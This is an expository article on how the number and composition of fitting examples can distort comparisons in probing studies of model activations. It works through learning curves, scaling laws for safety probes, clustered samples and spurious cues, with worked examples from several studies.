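# How the size and content of fitting data can distort probing studies of model representations

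## What does a probing study measure, and where can the fitting data distort it?

A probing study tests what information a trained neural network carries in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers run texts through the network, record the activations, and fit a small separate predictor, called a probe, to recover some property of each text from them, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true. If the probe does well on texts that weren't used to fit it, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property. Developers also use probes to monitor deployed language models, since a probe adds very little to the computation needed to run the model.

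A probe's score depends on both the network and the examples used to fit the probe. Two probes of the same network can score differently because one was fitted on more examples or on a different kind of text. So when a study reports that one model represents truth better than another, some or all of the gap may come from the fitting data.

### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called the activation, which each layer of the model revises in turn. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one of the open model families probed in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), the list has 3,584 entries. Researchers freeze the model while they fit a probe, so only the probe's weights change. The usual reference for the method is *Understanding intermediate layers using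 linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. It compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in the network without influencing it.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tests whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark wrote thousands of short statements from templates, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and labelled each one true or false. They recorded the activation at the last token, the full stop, because earlier tests suggested that the model gathers information about the whole sentence there. They then fitted linear probes to these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by the matching weight in *w* and adds up the results to give a single number, *w·h*, with a high value standing for "true".

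There are two common ways to choose the weights. Logistic regression converts the sum into a probability and adjusts *w* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The other method, which needs no optimisation, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones and uses the difference as *w*. Both methods estimate *w* from a particular batch of examples, so another batch would give a somewhat different *w*.

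The examples used to determine *w* make up the fitting set, and their number is the fit size. Researchers score the probe on a separate test set. Marks and Tegmark fitted on a random 80% of a dataset and used the remaining 20% when they tested on that same dataset; *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a 70/30 split. The test set needs to be separate because a probe can have far more weights than fitting examples. A linear probe with 3,584 weights can almost always separate the two classes perfectly in a fitting set of 32 examples, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe that overfits in this way would be meaningless.

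A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher output than a random negative one. If two true statements get outputs of 2.1 and 0.4 and two false ones get 0.9 and −0.3, the probe ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. Some studies report probe error, which is 1 minus the AUROC.

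### From scores to claims

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found that researchers take a high score to mean that the representation is of good quality, that the information is readable from it, or that a classifier can extract it. They take a low score as a sign that the property is absent or unusable. A score does not show whether the model itself uses a property that a probe can decode. Belinkov also points out that it is hard to tell whether a score such as 87.8 is high or low without something to compare it with.

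Most published claims are therefore comparisons. Some compare layers. *DePass* (2025) reports that probes for truthfulness become more accurate with depth in several Llama and Qwen models, often passing 90% in the middle-to-late layers, and concludes that factual signals become "increasingly linearly separable". Some compare models. Marks and Tegmark, for example, found that truth probes carry over to new topics better in larger models. Others compare checkpoints, the saved states of one model during training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that first memorises individual facts and only much later separates true from false linearly. Researchers also compare one model under different prompts.

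Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) formally define this kind of comparison in *On the data requirements of probing*. A probing configuration consists of a task with its dataset, a model that turns the texts into activations, and a type of probe. Two compared configurations share the task and, to avoid confounds, usually differ in either the model or the type of probe, but not both. The definition assumes a common dataset, but in practice the compared probes do not always use the same one.

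A lens is a related kind of readout that turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, so a researcher can see which words score highest. Some lenses need fitting on unlabelled text, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that changing this text can change the words a lens gives for the same activation.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Saying that a probe "had more data" can mean several things. The simplest is a larger fit size, *n*, the number of examples in the fitting set. Those examples come from a larger body of text, the fitting corpus, whose size is best counted in independent documents. The two sizes can differ greatly. Wu and Wei built a dataset for sycophancy, here meaning an assistant's agreement with a user's false claim, by placing each of 71,708 pairs of factual statements in ten different conversation formats, which produced 1,434,160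 rows. A probe fitted to a million of those rows has a fit size of a million, but the rows come from fewer than 72,000 pairs of statements.

The composition of the fitting corpus (its topics, languages, formats and label balance) is distinct from its size, but the two often change together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed a score. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y", holding out a fifth of them. When they added 1,980 statements of the form "x is smaller than y", accuracy on other datasets improved. They suggest that the opposite statements cancel out features that happen to correlate with truth in one of the two sets. That is plausible, but the fit size also doubled, from about 1,584 to about 3,168 statements, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effects of composition and size.

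Finally, the model's training corpus is the text from which the model itself learned. Two models usually differ in this too, and Belinkov points out that claims about models are hard to disentangle from the datasets behind them. A different training corpus can produce a real difference in representation because it changes the model, whereas a different fitting corpus changes only the probe. Belinkov noted in the same article that the effect of the probing dataset, "its size, composition, etc.", was not well studied.

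### Splitting an observed difference

Write S(A; n, C) for the score of a probe on model A with fit size n and fitting corpus C, averaged over fresh samples of that size. (A single fit scatters around this average, and the scatter is the refit variation.) The letters A and B can stand for two models, but equally for two layers, two checkpoints, or one model under two prompts. Both scores come from the same kind of probe and the same test. Now suppose that a study fitted its probe for A on nA examples from corpus CA, and its probe for B on nB examples from corpus CB. For any common n and C, the reported difference splits as follows:

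```
S(A; nA, CA) − S(B; nB, CB)
    =  [ S(A; n, C)   − S(B; n, C)   ]    difference at a common n and C
    +  [ S(A; nA, CA) − S(A; n, C)   ]    effect of A's own fitting data
    +  [ S(B; n, C)   − S(B; nB, CB) ]    effect of B's own fitting data
```

This holds because the added terms cancel. Each of the last two lines compares two scores of a single model, obtained with different fitting data, so neither line measures how A differs from B. Their sum is the confound. Both lines are zero when the two probes use the same n and C, and otherwise they can still cancel by chance.

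Measurements by Wu and Wei show how large these terms can get. One of their tasks is truth judgement, with pairs of statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" in place of "Army". They found that a probe that reads every layer and every token needs about 480 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and about 310,000 on the half-billion-parameter model. A study that used those two fit sizes would report no difference between the models. With a million labels each, the AUROCs are about 0.94 and 0.82. In the terms above, the difference at a common fit size is +0.12, the large model's shortage of labels contributes −0.14, the small model's slight shortage contributes +0.02, and the total is zero.

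The number of labels can also change which of two models ranks higher. In the same measurements, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches 0.85 with 200,000 labels. The 14-billion-parameter model reaches 0.80 with 2,100 labels and 0.90 with 17,000, which is still less than a tenth of what the smaller model had.

Fitting sets of equal size can still distort a comparison if their contents differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an experiment on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 15 instructions in its system prompt (the text placed ahead of a conversation) and 1,000 trials under each. The experimenters fitted a new truth probe for each instruction and scored it on trials in which the model dealt with a rival. The AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Because each instruction had its own fitting data and therefore its own probe, these scores cannot separate a change in the activations from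 a change in the probe. Even the lowest scores are therefore not enough to show that some prompts invert the model's representation of truth.

The first line of the split holds for any n and C, but its value can depend on which n and C the researcher picks. This is clearest in comparisons between layers. All the layers of a model process the same texts, so it is easy to give every layer's probe the same fitting set, which makes the two confounding terms zero. One layer's probe may still score higher with 200 examples and another's with 20,000.

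### How unequal fitting sets arise

When a study compares probes with mismatched fitting sets, the mismatch is unintended and usually comes from ordinary decisions that seem harmless individually. The most common is to use whatever labels exist. Zhu and colleagues found that the datasets in common probing suites range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000. According to Wu and Wei, the labels in many public safety datasets run out before the probe's score levels off, so where each probe stops on its learning curve depends on how many labels happened to be published.

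Rare labels make this worse. A developer who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have three confirmed cases and thousands of normal transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, imitated this situation with spam emails and a benchmark for dishonest answers. They fitted probes to between 1 and 10 positive examples with an equal number of negatives, and to the same positives with all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The additional negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. The model and the balanced test set were the same throughout. So if two teams each have five positive examples but only one has a large archive of normal cases, their probes could differ by about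 0.05 in AUROC even if their models are identical.

Filtering can also distort the fitting data. Researchers often keep only the items that a model answers correctly, because if the model cannot tell whether an email is spam, a probe's failure on that email is weak evidence of how the model represents spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim filter this way, by checking whether the model prefers "Yes" or "No" when asked. But if a study compares several models and filters the items separately for each, a stronger model will tend to keep more items, and the additional ones are likely to be harder, so both the size and the composition of the fitting data change. If the test items are filtered too, the models are also tested on different items. Wu and Wei avoided this in their sycophancy data by selecting items with a single small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and using the same items for every model. The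 resulting set is tilted towards facts that a very small model gets right.

If a filter leaves plenty of examples, the smaller fitting set may not distort the results, and this is easy to check by refitting the probe on fewer examples. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models hold but do not express, fitted its probe on the 2,000 questions left after several rounds of filtering. A probe fitted on only 1,000 did almost as well, which suggests that adding or removing a few hundred questions would not have changed the result. This check cannot detect the effect of a change in the mix of questions, though, because both fitting sets drew on the same kinds.

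Length limits distort the fitting data in a less obvious way. To save memory, researchers drop texts above some number of tokens. Models split text differently, so a limit of 512 tokens removes different documents for different models. The limit also skews the sample, because long documents differ from short ones in topic and format, and a model that breaks German or Chinese into many small pieces will lose more texts in those languages.

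The last common way for fitting data to distort a study is through reused probes and lenses. Fitting a readout to a large model takes time and computing power, so people download ones that others have released and accept the makers' choice of fitting data. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses publicly released lenses for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, both fitted on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Those two lenses at least share a source of text. A researcher who compares a downloaded lens with one fitted in-house on chat transcripts is comparing lenses fitted on different text, and may not know how many documents were used to fit the first.

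## How does the number of fitting examples change a probe's score?

Adding fitting examples usually raises a probe's score on the test set, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model stays frozen, so the whole rise comes from the probe. A plot of the score against the number of fitting examples is called a learning curve. Comparisons of probe scores can go wrong because learning curves differ in shape between models, layers and types of probe, and because a dataset with many rows may contain far fewer independent examples.

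### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A linear probe can fit random labels perfectly only while there are few examples relative to its weights. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how the chance of a perfect fit falls as examples are added. Take *n* points with random labels, and let *d* be the number of values that the probe can adjust: one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. As long as the points have no special alignment (in a plane, for instance, no three of them lie on one line), the probability that a linear probe can separate the labels perfectly is

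```
P = [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1) ] / 2^(n−1)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This equals the chance of getting fewer than *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Separation is therefore certain when *n* is no larger than *d*, and its probability is exactly one half when *n* is twice *d*.

For a large *d*, the probability drops sharply around that halfway point. A probe on the 3,584 activation values of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,585 adjustable values. The probability that it can separate random labels is about 98% at 7,000 examples, 50% at 7,170 and 2% at 7,340. Perfect accuracy on the fitting set therefore gives no information about the model when there are fewer examples than roughly twice the width of the activation.

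The threshold also depends on the model. It is about 1,800 examples for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose activations have 896 values, and about 16,400 for the 72-billion-parameter version, whose activations have 8,192. A perfect fit to 5,000 examples from each model would therefore be evidence about the small model but not the large one.

In practice, most researchers add a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting every example exactly. Activations may also lie close to a space with fewer dimensions than the activation vectors have components, which lowers the number of examples a probe can fit regardless of their labels. Despite both effects, accuracy on the fitting set remains an unreliable measure.

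### How estimation noise lowers the test score

A test set exposes a probe that has only memorised its examples, but it does not remove the effect of fit size. The probe whose weights are the difference between two class averages shows why, because each average comes from a limited sample and is a little off. When the probe scores a new text, it adds up the errors from all its weights, and this blurs the difference between the classes. (The same errors tilt the fitted direction, which matters if a researcher later intervenes along it.)

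In a simplified case, the size of the effect has a short formula. Suppose that the activations in each class scatter by one unit in every direction, independently, and that the two class averages are δ units apart. With *n* examples, half from each class, and *d* weights,

```
AUROC ≈ Φ( (δ / √2) / √(1 + 4d / (n δ²)) )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 4d/(nδ²) is the noise. It grows with the number of weights and shrinks as examples are added or as the classes move apart. With unlimited examples it vanishes, and the AUROC reaches its ceiling, Φ(δ/√2).

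Taking δ = 2 gives a ceiling of 0.92 whatever the width. The formula then gives these scores for activations as wide as those of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models:

| Fit size | 896 weights | 8,192 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Both representations were built to separate the classes equally well. A study that used 1,000 fitting examples for each would still report a gap of 0.17 in favour of the narrower one, because equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equally good fits.

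### Width can also raise a score

In other settings, longer activation vectors improve predictions. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) examined a claim that larger language models resemble human readers more closely. Earlier researchers had used linear regression on a language model's activations to predict how long people spend on each word, or how active their brains are in a scanner, and larger models gave better predictions. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give the regression more predictors.

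Lin and colleagues first repeated the comparison with 16 models whose final-layer activations have between 768 and 9,216 values. They fitted a regression for each model and measured the correlation between its predictions and the human data on held-out items. The correlation rose with model size on three of the five datasets, fell on one and showed no clear trend on the fifth.

Lin and colleagues then used the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from before and after training. Untrained models have random weights and have learned nothing about language, yet their predictions improved with size on four of the five datasets. In the last experiment, the researchers first fitted a predictor to the untrained model's activations, then used the trained model's activations only to predict what was left over. Larger models now contributed less than smaller ones on all five datasets, though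 the trend was not statistically significant on one.

The result for untrained models is good evidence that width alone can produce a trend with model size. The final reversal is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues suggest that language models differ more from human readers as they get larger. However, an untrained network still gives each word its own random vector, and a wider one may provide more usable information about which word a person was reading. Subtracting its predictions can therefore remove some information that the trained model also represents.

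Scores rose with width even in the smallest fitting set, where each regression had about 195 sentences and at least 512 predictors. The simplified formula would not have predicted this. The effect of extra width depends on how the useful information is spread over the activation and how the researcher fits the readout, so there is no simple correction such as dividing the number of examples by the number of weights.

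### Rows are not always independent examples

The largest fitting set in the reading study has 384,905 reading times, but they all come from 181 people who read the same ten stories. Probing studies have a similar problem when they take many tokens from each document. These tokens share a topic, a style and often a label, so the hundredth adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians use a formula for this that gives a useful approximation. If *n* examples come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group, the effective sample size is

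```
n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

If 10,000 tokens come from 100 documents (*m* = 100) and ρ is 0.1, the effective size is 10,000/10.9, or about 917. Taking ten times as many tokens from the same documents raises it only to about 991, and it can't exceed 1,000 however many tokens are added. Spreading the original 10,000 tokens over 1,000 documents raises it to about 5,260.

These figures are rough because the formula describes the error in a single average, with groups of equal size and one common correlation. A probe estimates hundreds or thousands of weights, and the correlation can differ for each. The formula also assumes that all the examples in a group have the same label. If a document supplies one positive and one negative example that are otherwise alike, whatever they share cancels in the comparison between classes, and the pair can be more informative than two unrelated examples.

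### Learning curves from 32 to a million labels

To trace full learning curves, Wu and Wei needed tasks that were hard at first and still had labels left when the score stopped rising. They tried 26 public safety datasets, and on 14 of these they could also test a simple classifier that uses only word counts. It separated the labels on all 14, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more on seven of them with only 32 labels, and none of the 14 allowed a learning curve beyond 31,623 labels.

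If a probe already scores 0.95 with the smallest fitting set, another 10,000 labels can add at most 0.05, so the dataset hides most of the effect of fit size. A researcher who checked only such datasets might conclude that fit size hardly matters for probes in general. Differences between models also look smaller on these datasets, because every probe scores close to 1.

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. The truth judgement and sycophancy sets use statements of fact. The policy-violation set pairs the same content with a rule it breaks and a rule it does not break. The general-harm set matches harmful requests with harmless versions that share most of their words. The last two sets put the same kind of requests inside jailbreaks (text meant to push a model into complying) and inside material an AI agent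 reads, such as emails and web pages.

Wu and Wei probed 20 base models, which haven't had the later training that turns models into assistants. The models came from five families and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, Wu and Wei fitted probes on fitting sets of ten sizes, from 32 to a million labels, repeated each fit on three random samples, and scored the probes on 36,000 test examples.

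They used two types of probe. The last-token probe reads one layer at the final token of the prompt. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token and outputs the highest smoothed score. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### The two scaling laws

For the all-layer probe, two formulas describe the results. *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *D* is the fit size, and *E* is the probe error:

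```
E(N)    = A · N^(−α)
E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)
```

The upper formula gives the error floor, which falls as models get larger. In the lower formula, the error starts at chance (0.5) and moves towards the floor as labels are added. The fraction at the end is the share of that distance still remaining. It equals one half when *D* is B/√N, so B sets how many labels the probe needs.

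On truth judgement with Qwen2.5, the fitted values are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. Each doubling of model size lowers the floor by about 14%. Wu and Wei also fitted the halfway point separately for each model and got about 8,200 labels for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 for the 72-billion-parameter one.

The last-token probe has 896 weights on the smallest model and 8,192 on the largest, but its halfway point falls from about 1,800 labels to 15. The simplified noise formula gave the opposite result for a wider activation, but it held the distance between the classes fixed and spread the noise evenly over all directions. In real models, the distance can grow with size, and the useful differences can lie in directions that are easier to find. For these tasks, that advantage more than makes up for the extra weights.

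The "floor" is also an estimate. Wu and Wei fitted the upper formula to the errors at a million labels, and a small model's error might still fall slightly with more labels.

### A worked reversal

The formulas show what happens when two models get different numbers of labels. For the 72-billion-parameter model with 500 labels, the floor is 0.15 × 72^(−0.22), or 0.059. D√N is about 4,243, so the share of the distance that remains is 3,400/7,643, or 0.445. The error is then 0.059 + 0.441 × 0.445, which is 0.255. The same calculation gives the other three values:

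| Model size | Error with 500 labels | Error with 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.469 | 0.176 |
| 72 billion | 0.255 | 0.059 |

The larger model is ahead in both columns. But if a study gives a million labels to the small model and 500 to the large one, it compares 0.176 with 0.255 and ranks the small model first. Matching the fit sizes restores the right order, but the gap still depends on the fit size. It is 0.214 with 500 labels and 0.117 with a million, so the difference is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the fit size.

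The reliability of these figures depends on the law's error. Across the 70 measurements for Qwen2.5 on this task, the root-mean-square error is 0.030 and the largest error is 0.115. The gap of 0.214 is well above both. The gap at a million labels depends almost entirely on the floors, where no model is more than 0.012 from the fitted line. The reversed gap of 0.079 is the least certain because it is smaller than the law's largest error.

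The measurements confirm that 0.255 is too high for the 72-billion-parameter model's error with 500 labels. The measured error is just under 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the small model with a million labels. The order of the two models still reverses, with the large model having the higher error, but only by about 0.02. The reversal would be much clearer with 240 labels for the large model, its halfway point, where its error is about 0.28.

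Even when two models' probes are fitted on the same number of labels, that number can determine which model scores higher. On the same truth task, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.15 with about 3,700 labels, while the 32-billion-parameter model needed 4,700 to reach 0.20. Yet the larger model reached 0.10 with 9,900 labels, while the smaller one needed 17,000. A study with 3,000 labels for each model would rank the smaller one higher, but a study with 10,000 for each would rank the larger one higher. These counts are interpolated between measured fit sizes, but the measurements at 3,162 and 10,000 labels also show the ranking reversing.

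### How the curves change with the model family and the probe

The constants vary widely between model families. The table gives Wu and Wei's values for the all-layer probe on truth judgement, the law's average prediction error, and the number of labels at which an 8-billion-parameter model would be halfway to its floor.

| Family | Sizes probed | A | α | B | Average miss | Halfway point at 8 billion |
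|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.030 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 2,848 | 0.017 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 1,449 | 0.015 | 510 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 1,252 | 0.021 | 440 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 404 | 0.017 | 140 |

With 500 labels each, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model would be 78% of the way from chance to its floor, the error that remains with plenty of labels, while a probe on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size would be only 29% of the way. Much of the difference between them at that fit size would therefore come from how quickly each probe improves with more labels. That speed may reflect a real property of the representation, and some researchers measure it directly through description length, but it is a different property from the floor.

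The shape of the curve also depends on the type of probe. The last-token probe improves more gradually as labels are added, so Wu and Wei gave its law another constant, g:

```
E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)
```

Setting g to 1 gives the earlier formula. For the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, the best fit has g = 0.61 and B = 304. Across the five families, g lies between 0.54 and 0.79.

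As a result, the better type of probe changes with the fit size. With 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe's AUROC is 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe first scores higher at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its lead is 0.08 on the smallest model and less than 0.005 on the two largest. A researcher using this comparison to test whether truth is spread over many layers could get either answer, depending on the number of labels.

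The same thing happens within a single layer. Wu and Wei compared a probe of the last token with one that also learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 token positions. With 100 labels, the simpler probe's error was lower by 0.028 to 0.065 on three model sizes. With 10,000 labels, the more complex probe's error was lower by 0.025 to 0.046. The more complex probe has more to estimate, so it does worse with few labels and improves more as labels are added.

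The formula fits some other tasks less well. On general harm and prompt injection, its predictions for the all-layer probe miss by an average of 0.040 and 0.045 when g is fixed at 1, and by 0.012 and 0.015 when g can vary. The square root of *N* is also a compromise. When Wu and Wei let each family have its own exponent on truth judgement, the values for the all-layer probe ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. The formula also does not carry over unchanged to assistants. For the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with the last-token probe, the constants from the base models predicted too high an error in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average.

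The laws are still useful for planning. After fitting them to the smaller models of a family, Wu and Wei predicted the next model's error at the largest fit size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. But for whole learning curves, only 47% of the predictions came that close. A researcher comparing two published scores with different fit sizes therefore can't rely on the laws to correct a difference of a few hundredths. Refitting both probes on samples of the same size is safer.

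### A reversal in a real study

A pilot study of computer-generated human movement shows how a small fitting set can mislead. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) studied diffusion models that turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into a few seconds of body movement. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, producing an estimate of the finished movement at every step. Ghorbani tested whether the models' layers hold information about the movement's physics that the estimate does not yet show.

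One property, balance, measures where the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies relative to the feet. Ghorbani predicted the balance of the finished movement in two ways. The first used a linear probe with 512 weights on a layer's activations. The second calculated balance directly from the model's current estimate and adjusted the result with a straight line, so it had only one input. The score was R², the share of the variation in balance that the predictions explain, which is 1 for perfect predictions.

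The pilot used 52 prompts for fitting and 12 for testing. The direct calculation scored 0.832 and the best layer 0.814, so the layer seemed to hold no extra information. In the main study, with about 200 fitting prompts at a time, the best layer scored higher, at 0.838 compared with 0.783 for the direct calculation.

Ghorbani then refitted the layer probe on fewer prompts from the main study. It scored 0.553 with 13 prompts, 0.744 with 52, 0.798 with 100 and about 0.838 with all of them. The direct calculation stayed between 0.780 and 0.783, so the probe overtook it somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts. Twelve test prompts were also too few to settle which readout was better. When Ghorbani applied the pilot's split to each of the main study's three runs, the layer's lead was −0.003, 0.022 and 0.049.

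The number of prompts in the pilot's fitting set is a better measure of how much independent data the probe had than the number of frames of movement, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and every four movements share a prompt. The set would have looked large if Ghorbani had counted frames. Its 52 prompts, with four movements each and 60 recorded frames per movement, give 12,480 frames, or about 24 for each of the probe's weights.

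The model computes its estimate from the layer's activations and the noisy input, so the estimate cannot contain anything about the final movement that those two lack. The layer's lower score in the pilot therefore cannot mean that the estimate had information from elsewhere. The layer's higher score in the main study should be interpreted with care for a different reason, which is that a trained probe was compared with a fixed calculation.

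### What changed when both readouts got the same care

To make the comparison fairer, Ghorbani tuned both readouts in the same way, using held-out prompts to choose between penalised linear regression and several small neural networks for each. The estimate's readout also received physical quantities calculated from the estimate. Across three pooled runs of the model, the estimate now scored 0.889 for balance and the layer scored 0.863. Adding the layer to the estimate changed the score by 0.000 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.001).

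A result of zero could also mean that the method could not detect a gain, especially since a readout with more inputs is harder to fit. Ghorbani tested this with a positive control, adding an artificial signal to the layer's activations that should raise R² for balance by 0.005. The procedure found a gain of 0.013, more than intended because the tuned readouts could use the signal better than a linear one. The method could therefore detect a very small gain for balance. For whether the body is off the ground, the overall AUROC hardly changed even with a stronger artificial signal, so the evidence for that property comes from a score that compares movements with the same prompt at the same frame.

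Fit size still affected the tuned comparison:

| Fitting prompts | Direct calculation | Tuned estimate | Tuned layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 0.617 |
| 50 | about 0.78 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| 200 | about 0.78 | 0.889 | 0.863 |

With 25 prompts, the one-number calculation beats both trained readouts. With 50 or more, the tuned estimate leads, but its lead over the layer shrinks from 0.081 to 0.026 as prompts are added, and the layer might catch up with much more data. The gain from adding the layer to the estimate stays between −0.003 and 0.003 at every fit size. Because this gain is steadier than the lead, it is better evidence on whether the layers hold anything the estimate lacks.

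The results were different for how fast the body falls during a jump. On a separate set of prompts with many jumps, Ghorbani found that the tuned layer scored higher than the tuned estimate at every fit size. Its lead was 0.113 with 50 prompts, 0.076 with 100 and 0.075 with 186. Adding the layer to the estimate raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 with the full set. For this property, the layer seems to hold information that the readouts could not get from the estimate, although the gain fades as the model removes more of the noise.

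A lead that levels off like this is much harder to attribute to a shortage of data than one that keeps shrinking. Still, the curve is flat only from 100 to 186 prompts, less than a doubling. In an older version of the same model, adding the layer gained about 0.02 with 50 and with 100 prompts but 0.076 with 192, so a study that stopped at 100 would have greatly underestimated the gain. A shrinking lead can also be real, as with the two Qwen2.5 models, where the gap narrows with more labels but persists at a million.

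### When the number of examples matters less

The score of Ghorbani's direct calculation barely changed between 13 and 200 prompts because fitting it only required estimating a straight line. A readout with few values to estimate generally reaches its final score with few examples. It may therefore be the best choice when labels are scarce, even if a more flexible probe would do better with more labels.

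Researchers also use "probe" for things they do not fit. In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) study why a model's accuracy on its training data diverges from its accuracy on new data during fine-tuning. Their probes are individual training examples that stay fixed throughout. For each one, they calculate how strongly its error depends on different parts of the model, then average how far these patterns lie from their mean.

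In that method, the number of probes is the sample size of an average. With 64 independent examples, the expected value of the average is only about 1.4% lower than with 512, because the factor (k − 1)/k for k examples rises from 0.984 to 0.998. Fewer examples make the result noisier, but the method has no probe weights to fit badly. So even if such a measure stays stable as the number of probes changes, a fitted probe with thousands of weights may not.

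## How do the contents of a labelled fitting corpus change what a probe learns?

Even with enough examples, a probe can learn the wrong property, because it uses anything in the activations that helps predict the labels in its fitting set. If most of the true statements in a set are short and most of the false ones are long, a direction that tracks length will predict the labels well, and the probe will use it. Topic, language and format can also act as cues, which are features that correlate with the label in the fitting corpus but are not the property the researcher wants to measure.

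### A property and a cue

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with artificial activations that contain one feature for the property, one for a cue, and many noise features. A version without the noise features is small enough to solve by hand.

Suppose the property is either +1 or −1, and so is the cue. The first feature equals the property plus random noise with a variance of 1. The second equals the cue plus noise with a variance of 0.25, so the cue is easier to read than the property, as a text's format often is. If the cue matches the property in a share κ of the fitting examples, the correlation between them is ρ = 2κ − 1. With plenty of examples, the weights that bring the outputs closest to the labels (by least squares) are in the ratio

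```
weight on property : weight on cue  =  (1.25 − ρ²) : ρ
```

The table shows the results when the cue and the property agree in 100%, 90% and 50% of the fitting examples. The last column is for a test set in which they always have opposite values.

| Agreement in the fitting set | Weight on the cue, relative to the property | AUROC on new examples from the same corpus | AUROC with the cue reversed |
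|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | above 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With 90% agreement, the probe scores 0.97 on held-out examples from its own corpus, compared with 0.92 for the probe that ignores the cue. A researcher who compared the two on an ordinary test set would choose the first, even though it ranks most pairs backwards when the cue is reversed. The ordinary test can't reveal this problem because the cue is as helpful in the test set as in the fitting set.

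If a cue agrees with the property on every example in the fitting set, their labels are identical, which is called aliasing. The fitting set then can't show whether the resulting probe is of the property or the cue.

When the cue agrees with the label in 50% of examples, it doesn't help predict the label, and the probe gives it no weight. Researchers call such a fitting set decorrelated. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs decorrelate topic and most of the wording from the label. Decorrelation can lower the probe's score on the original corpus, as it does here, and the lower score is then the better measure of the property.

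### Why more examples from the same corpus do not remove the cue

The ratio above does not depend on the number of examples. With more examples from the same corpus, the weights settle closer to that ratio, and the probe relies on the cue more consistently.

A probe with thousands of weights may memorise the few examples in which the cue is wrong, even when the property is so easy to read that those examples should shift almost all the weight to it. In one simulation, Holstege and colleagues used 1,000 examples, a property with little noise, and a cue that was on five times the property's scale and agreed with it in 90% of examples. When there were many noise features, ordinary logistic regression classified most examples by the cue and used the noise to fit the remaining 10%. Having more examples per noise feature makes the exceptions harder to memorise.

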